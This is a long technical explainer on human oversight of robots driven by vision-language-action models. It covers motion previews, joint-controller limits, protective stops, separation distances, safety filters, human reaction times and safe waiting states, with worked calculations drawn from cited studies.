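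Some policies explain their next action in words, which is slow. In *VisualThink-VLA*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 8.4 seconds per action for ECoT, a model that writes out its reasoning first, and 0.37 seconds for their own model. Theirs is faster because it replaces the text with compact visual information, such as object locations and recent movement, which it passes on as internal vectors. A reviewer would therefore have no written reasoning to read.

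#### A path on the camera image

A drawing can convey a movement much faster than text. *MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that plans the path of the robot's hand across the camera image before it computes an action. The path is a line through at most five points, which software can draw over the image. A person can draw a different line for the robot to follow, which Lee and colleagues found more reliable than correcting the robot in words. *Action-Sketcher* (2026) adds boxes around objects and arrows for the direction of movement. It produces this sketch along with each subtask, before the first chunk, so a reviewer could look at one sketch every few seconds instead of several chunks a second.

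A reviewer could spot a hand heading for the wrong object from either kind of drawing. But MolmoAct's line covers the whole remaining task rather than just the next chunk. Its points are spread evenly over that time, so in a ten-second task they are about 2.5 seconds apart, and the line does not show a detour between two of them. The line is also two-dimensional, so a gripper passing ten centimetres above a glass and one about to knock it over can follow the same line on the image. MolmoAct also estimates a depth map of the scene, but the map gives the distance to objects, not the height of the planned path. The line does not show the speed of the movement or the position of the elbow.

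#### A simulated preview

A simulator can show the whole arm in three dimensions. Operators of conventional robots already use such previews. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes previews in which a transparent, coloured copy of the robot performs the next motion on screen, and the operator checks it for collisions and impossible postures. Teams in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition for disaster-response robots, used previews when their robots had to climb out of a car, where a fall would have lost them the competition.

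Developers have begun to add the same review step to robots controlled by language models. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes software that turns every requested motion into a preview, lets the model inspect it, and then executes exactly that motion. If the robot deviates by more than a set tolerance, the software stops it and reports its position. *World Action Agent* (2026) lets a model adjust a pending grasp on screen before anything moves, though a grasp labeled "ready" may still fail. In both systems a model does the reviewing, but a person could look at the same preview.

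The main difficulty is that the preview has to stay accurate until the motion ends. Auriga's developers pause the simulation during the inspection, so the robot and the objects are exactly where the preview assumes. In a real kitchen, objects can move during the inspection. Chunk-based policies also respond to surprises by changing the planned motion, which can make the preview out of date. On a 50 Hz robot, π0.7 would replace a previewed chunk after half a second at most, and on the 20 Hz arms after 1.25 seconds at most. *πR²* (2026) updates the targets within a chunk as new readings arrive from the joints. This makes the robot more responsive, but the motion it carries out may no longer be the one that a person approved. Previews are therefore best suited to slow, self-contained motions among objects that stay put.

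#### A predicted video

Other models predict what the cameras will see. Cui and colleagues tested two policies, Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA, that predict video along with their actions. Such a video could show a reviewer the expected effect on objects, such as the toast leaving the rack, which an animation of the arm alone would not. *Thinking in Text and Images* (2026) describes a system that produces a sequence of captions and still pictures for the entire task before the robot starts. A person could study these for as long as necessary, but the system doesn't redraw them if the scene changes. Its developers don't claim that the link between the pictures and the robot's actions is perfectly interpretable.

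A predicted video can also be wrong, because it comes from the system under review. If the model treats a mug of coffee as empty, it can compute a motion that spills the coffee and a video in which nothing spills. Of the tested models, Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA were the most sensitive to a changed control rate. Cui and colleagues suspect that training on video with a fixed frame rate ties the actions to that rate. If so, the video could look right while the real arm moves too far or too fast.

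The table compares the four kinds of view on three things that are likely to matter in a home.

| View | Contact force | Grip | People nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw motion targets | No direct value | Commanded opening, but not whether the object is secure | Absent |
| Path on the camera image | Absent | Absent, unless the sketch marks a grasp point | Visible where they stood when the camera took the image |
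| Simulated preview | An estimate, if the simulator models contact | Finger positions; slipping only if weight and friction are right | Absent unless the software adds them |
| Predicted video | At most an indirect sign, such as a sponge bending | The object appears to stay in the hand, rightly or wrongly | The model's guess at where they will go |

Contact force is the hardest part of a planned motion to judge from a preview. When Vanjani and colleagues removed the force readings from their policy, the robot sometimes pressed the soap dispenser too hard and spilled the liquid. A drawn path or an animation of the arm would look much the same for a gentle press and a hard one, because the hand goes to nearly the same place. The targets specify positions, so if the dispenser stops the hand short of its target, the force depends on how hard the joint controller keeps pushing.

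## The joint controller: a thousand commands a second and limits set in advance

The joint controller uses one short calculation to set how hard it pushes, and repeats it as often as a thousand times a second. Nobody can review the results as they appear, so people influence this layer mainly by setting limits before the robot moves.

### One step of the calculation

Many joint controllers use the proportional-derivative law:

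torque = Kp × position error + Kd × velocity error

Torque is the turning force the motor applies to the joint, in newton-metres (N·m). The position error is the target angle minus the measured angle, in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). The velocity error is the target rotation speed minus the measured speed. Engineers choose the constants Kp and Kd, which are called gains. Kp works like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and Kd works like a damper that slows the joint before it overshoots.

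Suppose an elbow has a Kp of 100 and a Kd of 5. Its target is an angle of 1.00 radians and a velocity of zero. The sensors show it at 0.95 radians, turning towards the target at 0.4 radians a second. The position term is 100 × 0.05 = 5 N·m and the velocity term is 5 × (0 − 0.4) = −2 N·m, so the motor applies 3 N·m. A millisecond later, the joint has turned another 0.0004 radians and the controller repeats the calculation with the new readings.

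If a soap dispenser blocks the hand at 0.95 radians, the velocity term drops to zero and the torque stays at 5 N·m. The hand, 30 centimetres from the elbow, then pushes with a force of about 17 newtons. Doubling Kp would double the push, and so would a target twice as far behind the surface. An action chunk contains the target but not the gains.

### Why the loop runs so fast

A hand moving at half a metre a second travels 10 millimetres between commands at 50 Hz, but only half a millimetre at 1,000 Hz. If it hits a worktop and the contact force rises by 10 newtons per millimetre, the force can rise by up to 100 newtons before the next command at 50 Hz, and by up to 5 newtons at 1,000 Hz. Old sensor readings also cause vibration, because a late correction can push a joint in the direction it is already swinging, and stiffer joints tolerate less delay.

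A fall develops more slowly than a contact force. A humanoid tips over like an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a small lean grows by about 7% in 20 milliseconds. That is why the Unitree G1 in *WB-WAM* can track whole-body motion at 50 Hz while its motors receive commands at 500 Hz. But the robot can correct a lean only by pressing its feet against the floor, and the force under a foot changes as quickly as any other contact force.

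A reviewer can't tell from a single motor command what the robot is doing. A torque of 3 N·m at the elbow could be lifting a bowl or pressing on someone's wrist. To judge even that thousandth of a second of motion, the reviewer would need to know the arm's posture, its load, what it is touching, and the commands before and after.

### From readable code to a network

In Helix 02, a neural network called System 0 does this work. Figure says it replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code. The network has 10 million parameters, takes in the state of the joints and the motion of the body, and sends commands to the motors at 1,000 Hz. Figure trained it to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of human movement, adapted to the robot's joints. It did this entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 environments at once and varying their physical properties so that the network would also cope with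 a real robot and a real floor.

Figure lists no camera images among System 0's inputs. The network can respond to a shove that the sensors register, but it cannot detect a person the robot has not yet touched. The action policy or a separate safety system must therefore keep the robot at a distance from people.

With hand-written code, an engineer can find the line that caps the torque at the knee, check the number and see who last changed it. A network has no such line, and retraining can change all 10 million parameters at once. But reading the whole of the old program would take about 550 hours at 200 lines an hour, and the reader still wouldn't know how the robot behaves on a wet floor. With a network, engineers mainly lose the ability to trace a fault to its cause and correct only that.

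Testing can replace some of this. Engineers can push the robot, change the floor, disconnect a sensor and count the falls, but they learn little about rare failures this way. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a Siemens team interrupted the wireless safety link to a Unitree G1 twelve times, in four different ways. The robot came to a balanced standstill every time. Even if the twelve trials were independent, a robot that falls in 22% of such cases would have a 5% chance of passing them all.

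The same team cites a conventional emergency stop with an estimated 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours. Engineers calculate such a figure from the known failure rates of the components and the redundancy in the design, which here consists of two monitored switches that can each cut the power. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take about 400 million hours without a dangerous failure. A simulation of 200,000 robots running at normal speed could accumulate those hours in 85 days, but the result would be only as good as the simulator. Outsiders don't have even a small sample of trials for Helix 02. According to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, Figure gave no error rates and did not say how many attempts its kitchen video took.

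### Limits on torque, speed and space

Engineers can also place a short, readable check between the network and the motors. The simplest kind reduces any value above a maximum to that maximum. With a torque cap of 4 N·m, the elbow in the example could never press on the dispenser with more than about 13 newtons, whatever the action policy's target. The same cap might leave the arm too weak to lift a full pan, and a cap on a leg could make a humanoid fall, so engineers have to choose each cap with the task in mind.

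A limit on force can also limit speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes a method that allows a moving robot to touch a person as long as the impact transfers little enough energy. The highest permitted speed is F / √(k × m), where F is the maximum force for that part of the body, k is the body part's stiffness, and m is the product of the moving masses of the robot and the body part divided by their sum. With an illustrative force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, a 0.6-kilogram hand and a 5-kilogram robot arm, the highest permitted speed is 0.7 metres a second.

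Workspace bounds work similarly, for instance by keeping the gripper inside an imaginary box. All of these limits are stored settings that someone could alter. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of the main industrial robot standard requires protection, including checksums, against unauthorised changes. A checksum is a short code computed from the settings, and it no longer matches if one of them changes.

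### Protective stops

A protective stop halts the robot automatically when a sensor detects danger, such as a person entering the work area. Unlike an emergency stop button, it does not depend on anyone's reaction time. On a conventional robot arm, the most drastic version cuts the power, and the arm comes to rest.

A walking humanoid falls over if it loses power, so Ding and colleagues programmed their robot to stop by standing still, which works only while its balancing software works. They put the robot in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres with a row of light beams, called a light curtain, across the open side. When something breaks a beam, a safety-certified controller radios a stop command to the robot, and the robot's own software brings it to a standstill.

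Detecting the intrusion and delivering the stop command takes at most about 0.12 seconds at the measured wireless delays. The stop itself takes between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds, so the worst case is about 1.1 seconds. If the radio link fails, the robot can wait up to 0.19 seconds before it treats the silence as a stop command, which brings the total to almost 1.3 seconds. The stopping time depends heavily on when the command arrives, because a robot with one foot in the air usually has to put it down before it can stand still. Braking too hard can also cause a fall.

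Ding and colleagues could use established methods to assess everything up to the radio transmission. They could measure the rest but not certify it, because nobody has determined how often the balancing software fails.

### How far away a person has to be

The stopping time determines how much space a robot needs around it. The required separation is the sum of how far a person can travel before the robot stops, how far the robot travels while it reacts and then brakes, and margins for measurement error and for how far a person can reach in before a sensor responds.

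The table shows this calculation for an arm moving towards a person at 1 metre a second. The person walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second, a standard value for this purpose. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react, then brakes at 2 metres per second squared and takes another 0.5 seconds to stop. The margins are assumed to be 0.20 metres.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
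| Person's travel until the robot stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.5) | 0.96 |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's travel while braking | 1.0² ÷ (2 × 2.0) | 0.25 |
| Margins | assumed | 0.20 |
| **Required separation** | | **1.51** |

The person's own movement accounts for most of the distance. If the arm slows to a quarter of a metre a second, it stops sooner and the required separation falls to 0.60 metres. Speed and separation monitoring therefore slows the robot as someone approaches. In the robot cells of *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot's speed falls in proportion to how far the person has crossed the warning field, and reaches zero when they reach the protective field.

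The result holds only while its assumptions are true. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), the reaction takes 60 milliseconds longer, the brakes weaken to 1.2 metres per second squared and sensor uncertainty grows by 10 centimetres. The required separation increases by almost a metre, to about 2.86 metres, and the weaker brakes account for 0.70 metres of the increase. A heavier load or a worn brake can cause such a change without anyone editing a setting. The result also assumes that a person moves at 1.6 metres a second, which is wrong if they run.

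For the Siemens humanoid, a person at walking speed would cover 1.76 metres in the 1.1 seconds. A light curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide would add 0.13 metres for the reach of a hand, for a total of 1.89 metres. That is more than the shorter side of the cell, and it does not include the robot's own walking towards the curtain.

#### Where the rule stands now

Many papers cite the rule from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016) still lists the specification as published, but has marked it for revision since June 2025. *Collaborative Safety*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, describes the planned replacement, which deals with thresholds for physical contact.

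The separation rule is now in ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for industrial robot applications. ISO (2025) moved most of the older specification's requirements into this standard, putting speed and separation monitoring in clause 5.14.5 and the distance calculation in Annex L. Annex L is normative, so a robot installation must follow it to conform to the standard.

The standard covers workplaces with adult workers and restricted public access. Its companion for robot manufacturers, ISO 10218-1:2025, excludes consumer products for the home, according to Hartmann and colleagues. A humanoid in a home therefore falls outside both, although the physics of stopping it is the same. Ding and colleagues found no standard specifically for industrial humanoids.

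### Filters that change a command as little as possible

A safety filter checks each command just before the robot executes it. The filter passes safe commands on unchanged and replaces any other command with the closest safe one, so the robot can often continue its task instead of stopping.

Many filters define "safe" with a control barrier function. This is a quantity, h, that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter allows h to shrink only in proportion to its current value:

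rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Engineers choose the constant α, which sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. If the robot starts on the safe side and always follows the rule, h never drops below zero.

Suppose a hand is moving in a straight line towards a glass with a keep-out zone around it. If the hand is a distance h from the zone and approaches at speed v, then h shrinks at rate v, and the rule becomes v ≤ α × h. With α at 2 per second, the filter limits the hand to 20 cm per second when it is 10 cm from the zone.

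| Distance to zone | Fastest permitted approach | Policy's command | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0.3 m/s away | 0.3 m/s away |

The filter has to run often enough for this to work. If it updated once a second, a hand 0.10 metres from the zone would move at 0.2 metres a second for the whole second and end up 0.10 metres inside. At 150 Hz, the hand would move just over a millimetre before the next check. Moving obstacles make the rule stricter. If someone slides the glass towards the hand at 0.5 metres a second, then at 0.10 metres the hand has to retreat at 0.3 metres a second, and no safe command exists if the motors can't move it that fast.

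The separation rule fits the same scheme. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds h from the smallest predicted distance between person and robot during braking.

#### Results with vision-language-action models

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) added such a filter to π0.5 without retraining the model. The filter computes h from a three-dimensional map of occupied space and applies the rule to hundreds of points on the arm and any object it holds. In 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles, the share without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, and task success rose from 49.1% to 55.5%.

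The success rate rose in some tests but fell from 49.5% to 39.0% in those that varied the target object, often because the policy kept reaching for something that the filter stopped it from touching. With an earlier filter that protected only the hand, the robot had about three times as many collisions but completed about as many tasks safely. The remaining collisions came partly from obstacles outside the cameras' view and from objects that slipped in the gripper.

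On a real arm, the policy produced new chunks at 10 Hz, the map refreshed at 40 Hz and the filter ran at 150 Hz. The arm twice moved a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball kept getting in its way, and h stayed positive throughout. This demonstration did not measure a success rate, but it shows that a filter can respond to a hand that appears after the policy has computed its chunk.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a smaller improvement with a simpler filter that follows one hazard. In simulation, the share of episodes in which the robot disturbed the hazard fell from 65.62% to 27.27%. On a small physical arm, contact with the hazard fell from 11 of 16 episodes to 3, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11.

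The mathematical guarantee behind these filters requires knowing exactly where everything is. Agarwal's filter estimates the hazard's position from images, so its lower collision rate is an experimental result, not a guarantee. When no command satisfies the rule, the software executes the policy's original command, which is the least cautious option. A developer could have it stop the arm instead, though a moving object could still hit the stationary arm.

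### What the limits leave out

A filter must also distinguish objects the robot may touch from obstacles, because picking up a banana requires contact with the banana. Wilkinson and colleagues use an object detector to find the target and then delete it from the map of obstacles. Agarwal's system instead needs the name of the object to avoid, and in 6 of 624 episodes it protected the wrong object. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) separates targets from obstacles using the policy's attention, a measure of which parts of the image influence it. This saves computation, but if the policy has picked the wrong target, the filter may well allow contact with it.

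These limits apply only to motion and force, so they can allow a harmful action even when every object is correctly located. A cup of bleach and a cup of water can have the same shape and weight. If the robot carries the bleach to a child at a safe speed without touching anything else, no torque cap or separation rule will stop it.

Industrial safety practice leaves this question to people. The introduction to ISO's 2025 standard contrasts a robot that handles a small, hot metal bolt with one that handles a large box of paper tissues, and engineers are supposed to assess that difference before the robot starts work. This is feasible when a machine handles the same part all day, but a household robot picks up whatever it is told to. ISO (2025) also excludes acids and bases, and household bleach is a base.

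Researchers are trying to add limits that describe what a robot must do or avoid in a given task. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the safety filter takes a constraint written in words. It reduced collisions, but collision rates remained high in the grabbing and wiping tasks when it had to locate obstacles from images. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy a formal requirement, such as a minimum distance or a deadline, alongside the instruction. This raised compliance by 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points in drone simulations. However, the requirement is only an input, so nothing forces the policy to satisfy it.

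Google uses separate layers of protection for the meaning of an action and its physical safety. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the company's models are designed to stop work when people enter the robot's area, but warns that this is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

Someone who knows about the bleach could set useful limits in advance, such as a maximum tilt for that cup and a keep-out zone around the dining table. A filter could enforce both many times a second if the robot's cameras and software can tell that cup from the one with water.

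## How long a person needs, and what the robot does in the meantime

Gate review and watch-and-stop depend on a person responding in time, whereas a tilt limit or a keep-out zone works without anyone reacting during the motion. People take from a quarter of a second to more than ten seconds to respond, depending mainly on how much they have to understand first.

### The parts of a response

Suppose a remote reviewer is watching through a robot's cameras as its hand moves toward a glass. The images take time to arrive. The reviewer then has to notice the movement, realize that the hand will hit the glass, decide to intervene and press a button. The stop command takes time to reach the robot, and the robot takes time to brake. A reviewer in the same room has almost no transmission delay, and one who rejects a plan before the robot moves doesn't have to wait for it to brake.

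People respond fastest when they have nothing to understand or decide. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,469 adults pressed a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 0.23 seconds on average, including about 0.13 seconds to detect it.

Their fingers were already on the button. Reaching for one takes longer, by 0.11 to 0.17 seconds in the tests that Collins (1989) describes in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*. Those buttons were on a control unit that people held in one hand. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, estimate the reach with Fitts' law:

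reach time = I × log₂(D / S + 0.5)

Here D is the distance to the button, S is the button's size, and I is a constant of about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. For a 4-centimetre button 40 centimetres away, the formula gives 0.24 to 0.41 seconds, which can be longer than the whole simple reaction.

In another test by Helander and colleagues, nine men watched a real robot arm move back and forth and pressed a button when it went past its usual turning point. They took about 0.25 seconds to respond when the arm moved at 45 centimetres a second and 0.40 seconds at 15, because the overshoot was harder to see at the lower speed. The men had practised and knew which fault to expect.

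People react more slowly when they are surprised. In an earlier experiment that Helander and colleagues describe, people pressed a button to raise a robot arm, but the arm moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop. A person two standard deviations slower than average would have taken 1.42 seconds, so a safety margin based on the average would have been far too small for that person.

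### Understanding the scene

People need 0.39 to 0.60 seconds to detect and react to a road hazard from a single glance, according to MIT CSAIL's *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards*. A robot's mistakes are often less obvious. To see that a gripper is about to pull down a stack of plates, a reviewer has to know which plate the robot is supposed to take and how the stack is balanced.

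Drivers of automated cars face a similar problem when the car signals them to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers. They measure takeover time from the car's signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis they cite, the average over 520 cases was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars averaged 1.14 seconds, perhaps because those drivers were already watching for trouble.

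A substantial minority of drivers need much longer than the average. The time also depends on the scene. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A reviewer watching a cluttered kitchen with two people in it may well slow down in the same way.

Even these figures can understate how long drivers need to understand a situation, because they can turn the wheel before they know what is around the car. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites simulator results in which drivers looked up after 0.5 seconds and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but took about 3 seconds to check the mirrors. In another simulator study it cites, drivers needed at least 8 seconds' warning to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as drivers who had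 been in control throughout.

In their own experiment, 34 people watched animated motorway scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then marked the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, of which there were only four or six. Their accuracy on positions stopped improving at 7 to 12 seconds, while their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20. Reconstructing a scene from memory is harder than pressing stop, so a person needs less time than this to respond to an obvious emergency. The times are more relevant to a reviewer who turns to a robot in the middle of a task and has to judge whether its next step is safe for everyone in the room.

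### Deciding whether to step in

Experienced reviewers sometimes respond later than novices. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels and to send it a new destination if it ran into difficulty. Novices stepped in earlier, while people with more experience gave the robot time to solve the problem itself. Waiting is sensible when a robot is stuck at a dead end, but it would be dangerous when a robot's hand is closing on something fragile. Only five of the participants counted as experienced, so the difference may not be typical of experts.

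A robot can make the decision easier by showing what it intends to do. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people told a robot to stop when they saw it make a mistake. They took 9.47 seconds on average when the robot's eyes displayed additional information, and 10.32 seconds when the eyes were plain. Both times run from the start of the robot's program, not from when the mistake became visible, so they are not reaction times. The 0.85-second difference is small compared with the spread between trials.

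According to Helander and colleagues, a person can get hurt in two ways, by responding too late or by wrongly deciding that the movement is safe. Reviewers who stop the robot at the slightest doubt will miss few dangers but will cause many needless stops. Pressure to keep a production line moving makes them less willing to stop the robot. An employer who measures reviewers by how rarely they interrupt the robot should expect them to miss more dangers.

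### Adding a remote link

Some of the best figures on remote links come from robotaxi companies whose staff advise driverless cars from a distance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collects them. The average one-way delay ranged from about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, and the worst cases were 0.33 seconds at Zoox and 0.5 seconds at May Mobility. The delay can differ by direction. At Motional, information took 0.3 seconds to reach the operator and 0.08 seconds to get back to the car.

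Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives median one-way delays of 0.15 seconds for operators in the United States and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. If the return trip takes as long, the round trip takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. A robot hand moving at half a metre a second would travel 15 or 25 centimetres in that time, even if the reviewer reacted instantly.

Robotaxis can tolerate these delays because remote staff generally advise the car rather than steer it. The companies told the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But US accident investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, and a faster link would not necessarily have prevented this.

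### Two tests

Whether a reviewer is fast enough depends on what the response has to come before.

For gate review, the deadline is the moment when the robot needs the output. The slack is the time between then and the moment when the output is ready for inspection. Gate review works without delaying the robot if

link delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting ≤ slack

where the link delay covers both directions. The robot's stopping time doesn't count, because it has not started the motion under review. For single action chunks at 50 Hz, the slack is a few tenths of a second at most. At a subtask boundary it can be several seconds, if the planner works out the next step early.

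For watch-and-stop, the deadline is the harm itself, and the robot also has to brake:

link delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + stopping time ≤ time from first visible sign to harm

"Harm" here has to mean the last moment when stopping the robot would still help. A glass that slips from a robot's hand 0.9 metres above the floor lands in 0.43 seconds. Someone could press a button in that time, but stopping the arm would not keep the glass from hitting the floor. The reviewer would have to react to a sign before the slip, such as a poor grip, and there may not be one.

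If a reviewer takes five seconds instead of two to approve an action, a robot that can wait safely loses three seconds. The same delay in stopping a robot may give it time to break something or hurt someone. Watch-and-stop therefore has to allow for the slowest plausible response, whereas a gate can be planned around a typical one.

Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over better when they have somewhat more time than they need, but worse when they have far too much. Drivers lose alertness, or treat a very early request as a false alarm. If a planner requests approval a minute in advance, the reviewer could react the same way, and the kitchen might change before the step begins.

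### Two seconds of robot motion

Suppose a remote reviewer needs 2 seconds in total: 0.2 for the images to arrive, 0.3 to notice a problem, 0.8 to understand it, 0.3 to decide, 0.2 to press the button and 0.2 for the command to reach the robot. This split is an assumption, and the total is shorter than the average takeover time in the 520 cases.

The robot's hand moves at 0.5 metres a second. Its policy issues 50 motion targets a second and switches to a new chunk every half second. Its joint controller is assumed to run at 1,000 Hz. The table compares this robot with one whose hand moves at a fifth of that speed, and with an arm that holds still between two subtasks. Both moving hands brake at 2 metres per second squared.

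| During the 2-second response | Hand at 0.5 m/s | Hand at 0.1 m/s | Arm holding still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion targets | 100 | 100 | The same position throughout |
| Replans | 4 | 4 | None needed |
| Motor commands | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hand travel | 1 m | 0.2 m | 0 |
| Extra travel while braking | 6 cm | 0.3 cm | 0 |

Suppose the reviewer can first see that something is wrong when the robot's hand is 30 centimetres from a glass. At 0.5 metres a second, the hand reaches the glass after 0.6 seconds, 1.4 seconds before the stop command arrives. At 0.1 metres a second, the hand takes 3 seconds to reach the glass, so the reviewer can stop the robot with almost a second to spare.

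The slower hand receives just as many commands as the faster one, but each command moves it less, which helps the reviewer. In both cases, the robot has replanned four times by the time the reviewer's command arrives. It may have already corrected the mistake, or made a new one that the reviewer has not seen.

Pausing for two seconds between subtasks so a person can approve the next one only delays the robot, as long as it can safely stand still while it waits. Figure's kitchen demonstration had 61 actions, so a two-second approval before each would add 122 seconds and lengthen the four-minute run to about six minutes. If the planner could show the person each action 1.5 seconds before the robot was ready for it, the approvals would add only about 30 seconds.

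### What the robot does while it waits

A fixed arm is the easiest case because its base holds it up after it stops, so it can often stay where it is for as long as the reviewer needs. It still takes time to stop. According to Epson's *Appendix B*, a manual for one of its industrial arms, stopping time and distance depend on the speed, the load and how far the arm is extended. Where the arm stops also matters. For example, inside a hot toaster oven is a bad place for its gripper to be during a pause.

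#### A humanoid that has to balance

Ding and colleagues point out that a software fault or sensor failure is dangerous even after a humanoid has stopped, because the robot has to keep balancing. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses the term "safe-stoppable envelope" for the states from which the robot's backup controller can reliably bring it to a stable position. The robot must always stay inside this envelope because someone can press the stop button at any moment.

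In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to stop a simulated Unitree G1 and tested it from 179,650 starting postures and movements taken from recordings of people. The policy brought the robot to a stable stop in 96.4% of cases. Success stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres a second and declined at higher speeds.

The timing of the command made a large difference. In a second simulation, the robot imitated 59 clips of walking, dancing, sports and running, and the researchers triggered the stop close to the most dangerous moment of each clip. A network had scored how difficult it would be to stop at that moment. The stop failed in 9 of 510 trials on the clips scored as easier and in all 30 trials on those scored hardest.

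A remote reviewer can't time a stop to the robot's steps, especially over a link with a variable delay. Long and colleagues therefore have software determine how the robot responds to a stop command. If two networks both predict that the robot can stop upright, it does. Otherwise it lets itself fall with its joints resisting the movement. With gate review, the robot can avoid this problem by requesting approval only when it is standing on both feet.

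#### A pan that keeps heating

A task can become more dangerous while the robot waits for a review, even if the robot follows its stop command perfectly. Suppose a hob delivers 1,000 watts to a pan with 200 grams of oil. Ignoring heat losses, the oil warms by about 2.5 °C a second. It would warm by 5 °C during a two-second review, which hardly matters, but in twenty seconds it could go from 180 °C, a normal frying temperature, to 230 °C, at which many cooking oils start to smoke.

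Driverless cars have the same difficulty. According to *When Stopping Fails* (2026), in many incidents with failing automated vehicles, first responders had to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a different approach, in which the car keeps using whatever information it has while it waits for an answer, because the situation may resolve itself or require a different action.

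Procedures for remote driving also put safety before the request for help. In the sequence that experts describe in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the vehicle reaches a safe state before the remote operator takes over. A household robot could do the same if its developers defined a waiting state for each subtask. A robot that is frying could turn off the heat, one that is pouring could hold the jug upright, and a humanoid carrying dishes could put them down and stand on both feet.

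Like stop commands, the commands that lead to a waiting state should pass the gate without approval. The robot should also reach that state before it asks the reviewer a question that could take a while to answer.

### Continuing with old information

The robot can keep working on its last approved subtask while the reviewer considers the next one, but the information it has from the layer above gets older as the review goes on. Nobody seems to have measured how much this hurts the robot's performance under human review, but Yang and colleagues measured something related in their Leap-VLA experiments.

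In the simulated tasks, success fell from 97.5% when the robot got a new interpretation of the scene every 0.2 seconds to 82.9% at every second and 61.4% at every two seconds. The policy still computed new motion every half second. Computing motion more often did not make up for the slower interpretation. When the policy computed a new chunk of motion every 0.05 seconds, success dropped to 26.9% because the robot kept switching between plans that did not fit together.

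Including old interpretations in training was enough to bring success at the two-second rate back up to 91.8%. Success rose to 95.5% when the policy was also given the age of the interpretation and trained on partly erased images, with larger parts erased from older ones.

This experiment tested slow model updates in simulation, not human review, which could leave the policy using older information. Each new interpretation was nearly up to date when the policy received it and no more than about 1.5 seconds old when the policy last used it. If a person took two seconds to approve each one, it would be two seconds old on arrival. It would be almost four seconds old when the policy last used it, assuming the reviewer started on the next one immediately. A developer could train the policy for those delays, and the results are a good reason to try. But training can only help the policy cope with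 old information, so the policy would still have no information about a child who had walked into the kitchen since the last approved update.

### Slowing the robot down

People have long slowed robots down to give themselves time to react. Helander and colleagues describe a 1980s American standard that required industrial robots to have a slow speed of at most 25 centimetres a second, and a Japanese recommendation of 14 centimetres a second for people programming a robot at close range. Only the Japanese figure appears to have come from an experiment, the one in which the arm unexpectedly moved towards people. At 14 centimetres a second, an arm travels 20 centimetres in the slow reaction time of 1.42 seconds. The researchers expected a programmer's face to be 20 to 30 centimetres away, so an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would hit it, because it would travel 36 centimetres in the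 same time.

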